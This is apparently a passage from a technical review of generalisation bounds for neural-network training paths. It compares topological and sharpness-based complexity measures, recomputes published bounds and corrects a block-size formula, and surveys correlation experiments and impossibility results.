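The table compares the bounds on the Rademacher complexity of 500 iterates evenly spaced on a line, with L = B = 1 and 50,000 examples. All rows use the same constant in Massart's lemma. The cover bound uses its best radius, and the magnitude bound uses its best scale.

| Measure | Path length 0.05 | Path length 0.5 | Path length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
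| Finite Minkowski dimension | 0.0150 | 0.0159 | 0.0249 |
| Cover | 0.0120 | 0.0153 | 0.0158 |
| Lifetime sum, α = 1 | 0.0168 | 0.0201 | 0.0228 |
| Positive magnitude | 0.0100 | 0.0143 | 0.0158 |
| Centred count | 0.0004 | 0.0039 | 0.0158 |

The centred count gives the tightest bound on short paths, and on the longest path no other measure improves on the plain count. The lifetime sum gives the loosest or nearly the loosest bound throughout. It can beat the centred count only when a path has very many iterates for its length. With 50,000 examples and α = 1, the path needs at least about 59,000 iterates, because D is at most B and at most L times the tree length. For a continuous path of finite length, however, the lifetime sum gives a finite bound, while both counts are infinite.

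These comparisons concern guarantees, but Andreeva and colleagues say they mainly want a quantity that correlates with the generalisation gap, which a loose bound can still provide. Computing this quantity requires the distance between every pair of iterates. For large networks, they first randomly project the weights into fewer dimensions, which changes distances by about 5%, and they estimate ρ_S from 10% of the training data.

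### The set on which an optimiser settles

The measures so far start from a recorded path. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) instead uses the updates themselves to estimate the size of the set on which training settles. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature c by about 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, curvatures of 25, 1 and 5 give factors of −1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Only the first direction stretches, because its curvature is above 2/η = 20.

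At the edge of stability, the training loss keeps falling even though the largest curvature frequently exceeds 2/η, as Cohen and others observed in 2021. If training steps stretch some directions on average, nearby runs separate exponentially. But they can remain in a bounded region, because the loss is not quadratic and, farther out, its gradient can push them back. Repeated stretching and folding then tends to produce a fractal set.

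For SGD, this set depends on a fixed sequence of batches, ω, that extends endlessly into the past and future. If runs start from every point of a bounded region t steps in the past and all use the batches in ω, their present positions approach a set A_S(ω), the random pullback attractor, as t grows. This attractor exists if all runs eventually enter some bounded region and stay there.

The attractor describes where many runs are at one step, and it can differ greatly from the path of one run. In the Cantor example, every update shrinks distances by a factor of 3, so all starting points converge to the same position and the attractor is a single point. This point moves as new examples arrive, and over time its positions fill out the Cantor set. A bound over A_S(ω) therefore covers the current iterate from any start in the region, but not the earlier iterates of the run. Full-batch gradient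 descent is an exception because its update rule never changes, so the attractor is the same at every step and the whole late path approaches it.

### The sharpness dimension

At a point w, the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d of the derivative of one update are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks distances along d perpendicular directions. The stretching rates are

λ_k = E sup_{w ∈ A_S(ω)} log σ_k(w),

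where the expectation is over the batches. Let j be the largest number for which λ_1 + … + λ_j is not negative. The sharpness dimension is

dim_S = j + (λ_1 + … + λ_j) / |λ_{j+1}|.

It is 0 if λ_1 is negative, and d if the sum of all the rates is not negative.

Suppose the three factors above, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, apply everywhere. The rates are 0.405, −0.105 and −0.693, with running sums of 0.405, 0.300 and −0.393. So j = 2, and the dimension is 2 + 0.300/0.693 = 2.43.

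An example with a small cube shows where the formula comes from. One update turns a cube of side r into a box with sides 1.5r, 0.9r and 0.5r. Covering that box with cubes of side 0.5r takes about 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 cubes. After m updates, the side has shrunk by a factor of 2^m and the number of cubes has grown to about 5.4^m, so the dimension is log 5.4/log 2 = 2.43. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* uses this idea with ellipsoids to prove that the box-counting dimension of the attractor is at most dim_S. Kaplan and Yorke had proposed a similar formula for chaotic systems decades earlier.

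The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − ζ − γ, every δ below some threshold satisfies

G_S(A_S(ω)) ≤ 2Lδ + 2B √( 4 dim_S log(1/δ) / n ) + [ I_∞ + log(1/ζ) ] / √n + CB²/√n,

where I_∞ is the total mutual information between the sample and the attractor, and C is an unspecified constant. A second version bounds the expected gap under random set stability, without I_∞, by

2B/n + 2Lδ + 2β_n^(1/3) [ 1 + B √( 4 dim_S log(1/δ) ) ].

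Suppose that L = B = 1, there are 50,000 examples, and δ = 0.001 is below the threshold. For dim_S = 2.43, the dimension term in the first version is 0.073, while the second version gives 0.50 if β_n = 1/n. The dimension term in the first version stays below 1 only up to a dimension of about 450, and the whole second version stays below 1 only up to about 11.

A network's dimension may be much larger than that. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* reports that a large fraction of the curvatures in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, are close to 0. Directions with curvature near 0 barely shrink, so it takes many of them to balance one that stretches. If one direction grows by a factor of 1.5 and all the others shrink by a factor of 0.9999, the sharpness dimension is about 4,056, and the dimension term is 3.0.

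The threshold on δ may also be very small. The covering argument loses a factor of 3^d at each stage, where d is the number of weights if the model is a network. Grouping more and more updates into one stage makes this loss negligible. With the three rates above, a stage must contain about 20 updates before the logarithm of the lost factor falls to a tenth of the growth in the logarithm of the number of balls, and by then the balls are about a million times smaller.

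### What the sharpness theorem assumes

The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz, and the attractor must exist. The update must be twice differentiable in the weights, which for SGD means the loss must have three continuous derivatives. ReLU networks do not satisfy this, though some experiments in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* use them. No update may shrink a direction to zero at any point of the attractor, which for gradient descent rules out a curvature of exactly 1/η. The long-run rates at which updates expand volumes must also be the same across the attractor.

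The theorem also assumes that λ_1 is at least 0 and that the sum of all d rates is negative. The second condition makes dim_S smaller than the number of weights. When every direction contracts, the definition gives a dimension of 0, and adding a stretching direction can only raise it. The stretching at the edge of stability therefore does not cause the low dimension, although *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* presents the low dimension as a feature of training there.

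The definition also takes the largest stretching rate over the whole attractor, while the experiments compute the rates at a single set of weights near the end of training. With exact curvatures, the computed value is at or below the dimension in the theorem. The single-point computation has the advantage of needing only the curvatures in all directions at that point, with no record of the path.

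## Computing a bound for one training run

The block lemma bounds the expected worst-case gap by the Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples plus a stability term, and Tuci and colleagues evaluated it for real training runs. They bound the complexity with Massart's lemma for T iterates. With losses between 0 and 1, the quantity to compute is

2 √( 2 log T / J ) + 2Jβ_n.

T is known and J can be chosen freely, so only β_n requires an experiment. The figures below come from the January 2026 revision of the paper by Tuci and colleagues. They first posted the paper in July 2025.

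### The training runs

The first model is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. It has about 1.2 million weights and classifies CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The second is GraphSAGE, a network that takes graphs as input. It has about 0.2 million weights and classifies MNISTSuperpixels, a set of MNIST digits converted to graphs.

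Tuci and colleagues first trained each model to convergence, then fine-tuned it for 500 iterations with the Adam optimiser on data it had not seen. The data had to be new because the lemma requires starting weights that do not depend on the sample S. The path consists of the 500 fine-tuning iterates, so the bound does not cover the much longer training before them.

At every iteration they recorded the error on the training sample and on test data. They measured the worst-case gap as the largest difference between the two.

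### Estimating the stability parameter

The definition of random set stability compares two paths whose training samples differ in J examples. The estimate follows it closely, with J = 50:

1. Choose 50 positions in the training sample at random and put new examples there.
2. Fine-tune once on the original sample and once on the altered one, with the same seed, and keep all the iterates from both runs.
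3. Pick 500 examples that both runs trained on and 500 that neither run saw. For each pair of models, one from each run, compute the average difference between their losses on each set. With the 0–1 loss, this is the fraction of examples that one model classifies correctly and the other does not.
4. For each model in the first run, find the model in the second run with the smallest average difference. Of these 500 smallest values, keep the largest.
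5. Divide by 50, because the definition allows a difference of Jβ_n. Average over five seeds, and report the larger of the results for the two sets of examples.

The definition allows the search in step 4 to match iterates from different training steps. Two learning rates, two batch sizes, two models and five seeds require 80 fine-tuning runs. Tuci and colleagues report about 50 GPU hours for the stability analysis.

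### An error in the block size

The best J balances the two terms of the bound. Setting the derivative with respect to J to zero gives

√(2 log T) · J^(−3/2) = 2β_n, so J = 2^(−1/3) β_n^(−2/3) (log T)^(1/3).

In their appendix, Tuci and colleagues put (log T)^(−1/3) in the last factor, which makes J too small by a factor of 3.4 when T = 500. They then round J to the nearest divisor of n because the lemma splits the sample into equal blocks.

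Take the ViT with learning rate 10^(−4) and batch size 64, for which β_n = 0.000472. Here log T = 6.215, and the printed formula gives J = 71. A block size of 50 reproduces the published bound:

2 √(12.43/50) + 2 × 50 × 0.000472 = 0.997 + 0.047 = 1.044.

The correct formula gives J = 241, and the bound becomes

2 √(12.43/241) + 2 × 241 × 0.000472 = 0.454 + 0.228 = 0.682.

The first three numerical columns below come from Tuci and colleagues. The block sizes in brackets and the last two columns are this report's own calculations. Gaps and bounds are in percentage points.

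| Model, learning rate, batch size | 10⁴ β_n | Measured gap | Published bound (J) | Bound at the best J (J) | Same, with the sharper constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 10^(−4), 64 | 4.72 ± 0.52 | 10.24 ± 0.36 | 104.43 (50) | 68.2 (241) | 42.9 |
| ViT, 10^(−4), 128 | 5.52 ± 0.67 | 12.84 ± 0.55 | 105.24 (50) | 71.8 (217) | 45.2 |
| ViT, 10^(−5), 64 | 2.16 ± 0.36 | 7.16 ± 0.33 | 68.47 (125) | 52.5 (405) | 33.1 |
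| ViT, 10^(−5), 128 | 2.24 ± 0.22 | 6.36 ± 0.33 | 68.67 (125) | 53.2 (396) | 33.5 |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−4), 64 | 2.56 ± 0.36 | 5.48 ± 0.36 | 75.63 (100) | 55.6 (362) | 35.0 |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−4), 128 | 2.64 ± 0.22 | 5.20 ± 0.40 | 75.79 (100) | 56.2 (355) | 35.4 |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−5), 64 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 4.60 ± 0.14 | 47.79 (250) | 35.0 (912) | 22.1 |
| GraphSAGE, 10^(−5), 128 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 4.84 ± 0.17 | 48.59 (250) | 37.7 (786) | 23.8 |

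The error made the published bounds larger than necessary, so it does not invalidate them. Correcting it lowers the two vacuous entries, those above 100, to about 70. If n is 5,000, which would explain all eight published block sizes, rounding J to a divisor of n raises each corrected bound by less than 2 points.

The last column uses the version of Massart's lemma for losses centred at 1/2, which halves the complexity term at any given J. After choosing J again, this divides the whole bound by 1.59. The published bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps, and the bounds in the last column are 3.5 to 7 times the measured gaps. The improvement needs no new experiment, but it relies on the same estimates of β_n.

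### Whether β_n is large enough

With the best choice of J, the bound in the fifth column equals 3(4β_n log T)^(1/3), which reaches 1 when β_n is about 0.0015. The bound would therefore be vacuous if the estimate of β_n were too small by a factor of 2.7 in the second row, or 23 in the seventh.

The estimates are probably too small. The definition requires the difference to be at most Jβ_n for every possible example, and Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that using a finite set of examples makes their estimate optimistic. Their main text says they take the largest difference over the examples, but the algorithm in the appendix takes the average, and the published values fit the average. In the first row, 0.000472 × 50 × 500 = 11.8, or 59 disagreements in total over five seeds, and the other rows also give whole-number totals. The seventh row is based on only eight disagreements.

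With the 0–1 loss, the choice between the average and the maximum matters a lot. On any one example, five seeds can only give a disagreement rate of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. A single disagreement would therefore make β_n at least 0.2/50 = 0.004 and the bound in the fifth column at least 1.39.

The proof of the lemma requires a weaker condition than the definition does. It replaces the model w* with its counterpart v_k inside an expectation over the data, so their losses only have to be close on average, both on fresh examples and on the examples removed from the training sample. The algorithm in the appendix never evaluates the models on the removed examples, although the two runs should differ most on those.

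This can go badly wrong for the model that memorises coin flips. Two memorisers trained on samples that differ in 50 examples give the same predictions on inputs in both samples and predict 0 on inputs in neither, so the estimated β_n would be 0. For a path containing only that model, log T is also 0, so the computed bound would be 0, while the true gap is 1/2.

In the actual experiment, the two models' expected losses on the removed examples at step k should differ by exactly the expected generalisation gap at that step, however many examples we replace. This follows from the exchange argument for the stability of a single model.

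In the first row, this difference should be about 10 points if the largest gap occurs at a similar step in each run. The estimated β_n allows only 50 × 0.000472, or 2.4 points. In the other rows, the measured gap is also about 4 to 14 times what the estimate allows. A model from another step of the second run might be a closer match, but it would have to match on examples that were not used in that run. So the estimates probably do not satisfy the definition.

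The final bounds may still be correct, because the lemma uses the allowance only at the chosen block size. At J = 241, the allowance in the first row is 11.4 points, slightly more than the gap. At J = 152, the best choice with the sharper constant, the allowance is only 7.2 points.

A better experiment would replace as many examples as the block size to be used. It would then measure the average loss difference between each model and its counterpart, both on fresh examples (D_new) and on the removed ones (D_out). The same proof gives the bound

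2 E Rad_S̃(W_{S,U}) + D_new + D_out,

where S̃ is the block of J fresh examples. This avoids both the extrapolation from 50 examples and the requirement that the difference be small at every possible example. D_new and D_out would still be estimates, with sampling error from a limited number of runs.

### No geometry in the computed bound

Tuci and colleagues present their theorems as the first fully computable topological bounds for optimisers used in practice. But the numbers in the table use the plain count, so they depend on the path only through T and β_n. Tuci and colleagues chose this count to avoid the computation needed for Lipschitz constants, which the bounds based on lifetime sums and on positive magnitude both require.

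For the 0–1 loss, those measures could not have improved the result. If the two closest iterates are a distance d apart and disagree on at least one possible input, their losses differ by 1 on that input, so the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 1/d. Every edge of the minimum spanning tree has length at least d, so K E_α is at least 2(T − 1) for every α, and the lifetime bound exceeds the plain count. Positive magnitude does no better, because its best scale in the first row is about s = 55, and multiplying distances by sL puts all iterates at least 55 apart. Its value is then practically 500, the number of distinct points.

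The centred count could help because it needs no Lipschitz constant. If every iterate's loss differed from a reference iterate's loss on at most 10% of the examples in a fresh block, the bound in the first row would fall from 0.68 to 0.32. This would require recording how often the iterates disagree on held-out data.

A smooth loss would suit the topological measures better, but the constant L would have to hold for every possible example. Sampling gradients on a test set can only estimate L from below, and the same problem arises with β_n.

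### What the numbers say about a single run

The lemma bounds an average over training samples and seeds, so even with a correct β_n, the table gives no guarantee for a particular run. If the worst-case gap is never negative and averages at most 0.35, then by Markov's inequality it is below 0.70 in at least half of all runs. At 95% confidence, the same inequality gives a useless limit of 7. A McDiarmid term is not available because the experiment estimates stability only on average over seeds.

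Using the experiment's 500 unseen examples as a test set gives a stronger guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 500 iterates show that, with 95% confidence, every iterate's expected risk is at most 0.096 above its average loss on those examples. If the largest difference between test and training loss is 0.10, as in the first row, every iterate in that run has a gap below 0.20. The block lemma's bound is 0.68, or 0.43 with the sharper constant, and holds only on average.

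One reason to study stability is to understand why the gap is small, which a test set cannot show. But if the only goal is to certify a trained model, the held-out examples are better used for testing than for estimating β_n.

The learning rates reported for this experiment are also inconsistent. The main text gives 10^(−6) and 10^(−5), while the table gives 10^(−5) and 10^(−4). Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which values produced the four rows labelled 10^(−4).

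### A checklist for reading a bound

Leroux and colleagues sort the published bounds by hypothesis set, complexity measure, information term, type of guarantee and assumptions. For a bound with numbers attached, four questions are worth asking:

1. Which set does it cover? It may be the final model, the late iterates, the whole path or the set on which the optimiser settles. Check when the path begins and whether its starting weights are independent of the sample.
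2. What is the probability statement? A bound can hold on average, with high probability over samples, or with high probability over samples and runs together. Check also whether it allows a stopping time or a parameter chosen after training.
3. Which terms did someone compute? Put the reported values into the theorem and see whether they reproduce the result. A plot may show only one term, and a simple count may have replaced the complexity measure in the title.
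4. Which terms are estimates from below? A maximum over a few examples, seeds or replacements can miss the worst case. Work out how much larger the true value would have to be to make the bound vacuous, and whether the experiment could have detected a value that large.

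## Testing whether the bounds predict generalisation

Most experiments on path bounds compute only the term for the size of the path, and check whether runs with larger values have larger generalisation gaps. This tests how well the term ranks runs, not whether the bound is valid. A quantity can rank runs well even if it doesn't bound the gap. Some valid bounds also can't distinguish good runs from bad ones. For example, when losses are at most 1, a bound of 1 holds for every run.

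### Scoring a grid of training runs

The usual experiment trains one network many times with different learning rates (step sizes) and batch sizes, often six of each. It then compares every pair of runs. A pair is concordant if the run with the larger path measure also has the larger gap, and discordant if it has the smaller gap. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

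A grid of 36 runs has 630 pairs, and τ = 0.6 means that 80% of them are in the right order.

A measure can have a high τ even if it captures the effect of only one hyperparameter. Suppose the gap depends mainly on the learning rate, and the batch size affects the ordering only among runs with equal learning rates. If a measure orders the learning rates correctly but the batch sizes in reverse, only the 90 pairs with equal learning rates are discordant, so τ = (540 − 90)/630 = 0.71.

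Jiang and colleagues introduced granulated coefficients in 2020 to detect this. The coefficient ψ_LR is the average τ over groups of runs in which only the learning rate varies, and ψ_BS is the same average for the batch size. In the example they are 1 and −1, so their average is 0.

### Fractal dimension as a predictor

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proposed predicting the generalisation gap from the persistent-homology dimension of the path, which equals the box-counting dimension for bounded sets. A recorded path is finite, so its true dimension is 0, and they instead estimate a dimension from how the length of a minimum spanning tree grows with the number of points. They draw random subsets of N iterates for increasing N, compute the tree length for each, and fit a line to log length against log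 N. If the slope is m, the estimate is 1/(1 − m). For example, the tree length is roughly constant for points along a curve, so m = 0 and the estimate is 1, while for points scattered over a square it is of order √N, so m = 1/2 and the estimate is 2.

Birdal and colleagues reported a high correlation between the estimated dimension and the generalisation gap for every optimiser they tried. They also found that adding the dimension to the training loss as a penalty improved test accuracy, most of all at learning rates and batch sizes that otherwise gave poor results. Their theorem also contains a constant that limits the dependence between path and sample, much as total mutual information does, but the estimated dimension does not include this constant.

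Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) examined these correlations more closely in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They repeated the 6 × 6 grid from *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions*, using SGD with a constant learning rate. They trained fully connected networks on California house prices and on MNIST, and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They trained each network to convergence and then for another 5,000 iterations, which formed the path. They computed the dimension using both the Euclidean distance between weights and the average difference in training losses. For comparison, they included the length of the final weight vector and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table gives the correlation τ between each of these quantities and the generalisation gap.

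| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight length | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The dimensions correlate positively with the generalisation gap, as the bounds suggest, except for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet. That experiment used only one seed, and several runs with high learning rates had a very high loss-based dimension but a small gap. Tan and colleagues could not explain these runs.

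On the three classification problems, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the generalisation gap better than either dimension does, and we know this ratio before training starts. The length of the weight vector predicts the gap better than both dimensions on every problem, but its correlation with the gap changes sign between regression and classification.

### Confounding by the training settings

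Changing the learning rate might affect both the dimension and the generalisation gap, even if the two are not directly linked. Granulated coefficients cannot rule this out, because ψ_LR compares runs that differ in learning rate.

Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size, regressed both quantities on the learning rate, and correlated the residuals. On MNIST with five layers, the Euclidean dimension kept a significant correlation at only one of six batch sizes. With seven layers, the loss-based dimension kept a significant correlation at all six, though τ fell from 0.62 at a batch size of 32 to 0.21 at 256.

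On the house prices, the correlation for the loss-based dimension often had the wrong sign after this adjustment. It was significantly negative in seven of the twelve combinations of network and batch size, reaching −0.66, and significantly positive in one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because the learning rate explains its correlation in fewer cases. But this treats the negative correlations as evidence for the measure, and a bound that grows with dimension gives no reason to expect them.

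A second test looks for dependence between dimension and gap among runs with the same learning rate and batch size. It computes their mutual information, shuffles the values within each setting, and computes it again. On MNIST, 20 of 24 such tests found no significant dependence, though with ten seeds per setting they could have missed a weak one. On the house prices, most tests did find dependence. Mutual information doesn't show its direction, however, and the negative correlations above suggest that in some cases a larger dimension goes with a smaller gap, contrary to the bounds.

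### Poor starting points and wider networks

Two further experiments keep the learning rate and batch size constant, so neither setting can confound the result. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels on the training inputs, then trained them on the true labels. Networks that start this way generalise worse, but for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower than after an ordinary start. For AlexNet both were higher, consistent with its worse generalisation. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that separates the cases where the dimensions track generalisation from those where they don't.

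These failures do not contradict the theorems. The poor starting weights have already adapted to the training inputs, so the dependence term may be larger for these runs. Tan and colleagues suspect that this term dominates the bound in some of their experiments.

The second experiment varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As width grew, test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, a pattern called double descent. The gap changed in only one direction over the range containing the dip. The Euclidean dimension followed test accuracy instead of the gap, and the loss-based dimension was unstable. This experiment used three seeds, and some widths never reached 100% training accuracy.

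### Lifetime sums and magnitude

Andreeva and colleagues later tested the dimension again and ran the first tests of lifetime sums and positive magnitude on transformers and graph networks. They started from a trained network, ran Adam for 5,000 iterations at each of 36 settings, and defined the gap as the worst test error minus the final training error. The results below use the loss-based distance. Swin is another vision transformer, GatedGCN is a graph network, and the magnitude is at scale √n.

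| Network and data | Measure | ψ_LR | ψ_BS | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Dimension | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.61 |
| | Lifetime sum | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| | Positive magnitude | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | Dimension | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| | Lifetime sum | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| | Positive magnitude | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| GraphSAGE, MNISTSuperpixels | Dimension | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
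| | Lifetime sum | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| | Positive magnitude | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GatedGCN, MNISTSuperpixels | Dimension | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| | Lifetime sum | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| | Positive magnitude | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

On the two transformers, the dimension, like the measure in the example above, orders the learning rates well but the batch sizes in reverse, and τ is still at least 0.50. Lifetime sums and positive magnitude have the correct sign for batch size.

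The results depend on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distances on the ViT, ψ_BS is −0.31 for the lifetime sum and −0.59 for positive magnitude. Andreeva and colleagues think the random projections they use to save memory may partly explain these negative values. They also found that ordinary magnitude does better than positive magnitude on both graph networks, although their theorem covers only positive magnitude.

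The scores for learning rate are less informative. Nine of the 18 measures tested on the ViT have the same ψ_LR of 0.95, including Euclidean ones that fail on batch size. This would happen if each of them increased with the learning rate, which is plausible because larger steps spread the iterates out. Andreeva and colleagues do not score the learning rate itself for comparison, and their main experiments include no adversarial starts or changes of width. They therefore answer the criticism only for batch size.

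### When the sample grows

Tuci and colleagues added the sample size n to the grid, which covered four learning rates, four batch sizes and five values of n. At each n, they fitted a line to the lifetime sum as a function of the generalisation gap. The line became steeper as n grew, for both the ViT and GraphSAGE. They regard this as strong support for their theorem, in which the factor β_n^(1/3) multiplies the lifetime term. If β_n falls as n grows, the same gap should correspond to a larger lifetime sum.

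The theorem implies less than this. For losses between 0 and 1, its bound is

β_n^(1/3) [ 4 + 2 √( 2 log(1 + K E_1) ) ].

In the eight settings for which Tuci and colleagues estimated β_n, the first term alone is between 0.16 and 0.33, which is larger than the measured gaps of 0.05 to 0.13. The inequality therefore holds however small the lifetime sum is, so with β_n of this size it does not predict a slope.

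At a fixed learning rate, the lifetime sum also rose with the sample size before levelling off. The generalisation gap normally shrinks with more data, so the lifetime sum cannot be used to compare runs with different sample sizes unless something like β_n corrects for n. The lifetime sum correlated less strongly with the gap at larger n, especially for GraphSAGE. Tuci and colleagues suggest that training on more data makes it harder to reach a local minimum.

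We can also test how well β_n predicts generalisation. The computed bounds use the same number of iterates for every run, so they rank the runs by β_n alone. For each network, β_n orders five of the six pairs of settings correctly, which gives τ = 0.67. It orders every pair with different learning rates correctly, but only two of the four pairs that differ only in batch size, so in this small comparison it does better than chance only when the learning rates differ.

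### Runs at the edge of stability

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* compares the path measures with the sharpness dimension. Its smallest network has three layers and 12,960 weights, so every curvature can be computed exactly. This network was trained on MNIST by SGD with five learning rates and five batch sizes. Neither version of the persistent-homology dimension tracked the generalisation gap. Lifetime sums had a weak positive correlation with the gap, the largest stretching rate had a weak negative one, and the sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation.

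On a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, the ranking was less clear. The exact calculation was no longer feasible, so the experiment used a randomised method to estimate the distribution of curvatures. The persistent-homology dimension of the last 5,000 training iterations had the best average granulated coefficient. The sharpness dimension was close behind and had the highest τ. Its advantage in τ therefore depends on pairs of runs that differ in both settings.

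The learning rate η enters the sharpness dimension through the factors |1 − ηc|, where c is a curvature. If ηc is small in every direction, each rate log|1 − ηc| is about −ηc, so doubling η roughly doubles every rate and leaves the dimension almost unchanged. At the edge of stability, ηc is about 2 in the sharpest direction, so this approximation fails there and the effect of η cancels only partly. It would help to compare the dimension with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, but the experiments do not include this comparison.

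The paper also studies grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. The task was addition modulo 97, with 40% of all input pairs used for training. Over 100 checkpoints from each run, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap about as well as, or better than, lifetime sums and standard curvature measures. Such correlations are easy to obtain, because any quantity that falls during training will correlate with a gap that also falls. In one run of a three-layer network, the sharpness dimension dropped sharply as the network grokked, but rose again after test accuracy had reached 100%. The other measures fell steadily. The paper takes the rise as a sign that the dimension reflects phases of training, but a predictor of the gap should not rise at that point.

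The largest model was GPT-2, trained from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations across SGD, SGD with momentum and the Adam variant AdamW. The persistent-homology dimension and lifetime sums were useful in some settings. The largest curvature had a strong negative correlation under AdamW.

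These results provide limited support for the theorem. It assumes smoothness, which excludes networks with ReLU units. The small MNIST network, where the sharpness dimension did best, uses ReLU units, as does one of the grokking networks. For GPT-2, the estimates use the factors |1 − ηc| for all three optimisers. Those factors describe a plain gradient step, but AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so the number computed for AdamW is not the sharpness dimension of the optimiser that trained the model.

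### What correlation shows without the dependence term

The path measures above all leave out the dependence between path and sample. If the dependence term were equal for all runs in a grid, ranking the runs by path size would also rank them by the bound. Nobody has computed the term for these runs, but it probably varies across a grid, because the bound on the dependence for Langevin dynamics grows with the step size and the squared length of the gradients.

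The information term is probably also the larger of the two. With 5,000 iterates, 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma with the sharper constant shows that twice the Rademacher complexity is at most 0.018, whatever the shape of the path. A network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 0.10. For the information bound to hold at 95% confidence, the information term must therefore be at least 0.082, which requires a total mutual information of about 70.

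In the experiments, the path begins at a network that has already fitted its training data, so most of the generalisation gap is present at the first recorded iterate. A single iterate has zero Rademacher complexity. The information bounds therefore do not explain why the size of the later path should correlate with the gap. The correlation could still be useful for choosing settings, but it needs another explanation, such as a common effect of learning rate and curvature. In the block lemma, the path's complexity makes up a larger share of the bound, but β_n also varies from run to run.

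### Whether any measure can be tight on every distribution

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was tight in every case. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues ask whether any bound can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every algorithm and every data distribution.

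Consider first a bound R(w) ≤ R_S(w) + C(w, S), where C depends only on the trained model and the sample. Take the algorithm that returns, among all models that fit the sample exactly, the one with the smallest C. The true labelling rule h also fits the sample, so the returned model satisfies

R(w) ≤ C(w, S) ≤ C(h, S).

Gastpar and colleagues call a setting overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the possible rules from n examples. Any given algorithm then has a risk of at least α on some distributions, so a valid bound C(h, S) on the risk of its output h must be at least α too. But h has zero risk when it is the true rule, so the bound then exceeds the risk by at least α for an algorithm that returns h.

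Their quantitative version uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. With at most d/2 training examples, no estimate based on the model and the sample can reliably be accurate to better than about 1/8. This failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

Path measures use more information, because they also depend on the training algorithm. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of rules, no bound computed from the algorithm and the sample is tight on all distributions.

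Their main example uses parities, rules that check whether a chosen subset of the input bits has an odd number of ones. A small sample can fit both a parity that the algorithm learns and one that it does not. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the same trained model has risk 0 if the first parity is the true rule and 1/2 if the second is. The best single estimate of the risk is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in either case. With 11 labels and linear rules, the disagreement rises to 10/11 and the error of the best estimate to 0.45.

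The dimension, lifetime sum and magnitude of a path are all functions of the algorithm, its random seed and the sample, so the trade-off applies to any bound that uses only these quantities. Total mutual information also depends on the data distribution, so the trade-off does not apply to bounds that include it. Gastpar and colleagues note that such bounds can be tight, and recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

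Ranking runs is easier than estimating their risk, and these theorems do not rule out ranking them on a single dataset. Each grid above keeps the data distribution fixed and varies only the training settings, except that Tuci and colleagues also vary the sample size. Chen and colleagues tested their kernel bound by replacing some labels with random ones, which is a harder test because it changes the distribution while the training settings stay the same.
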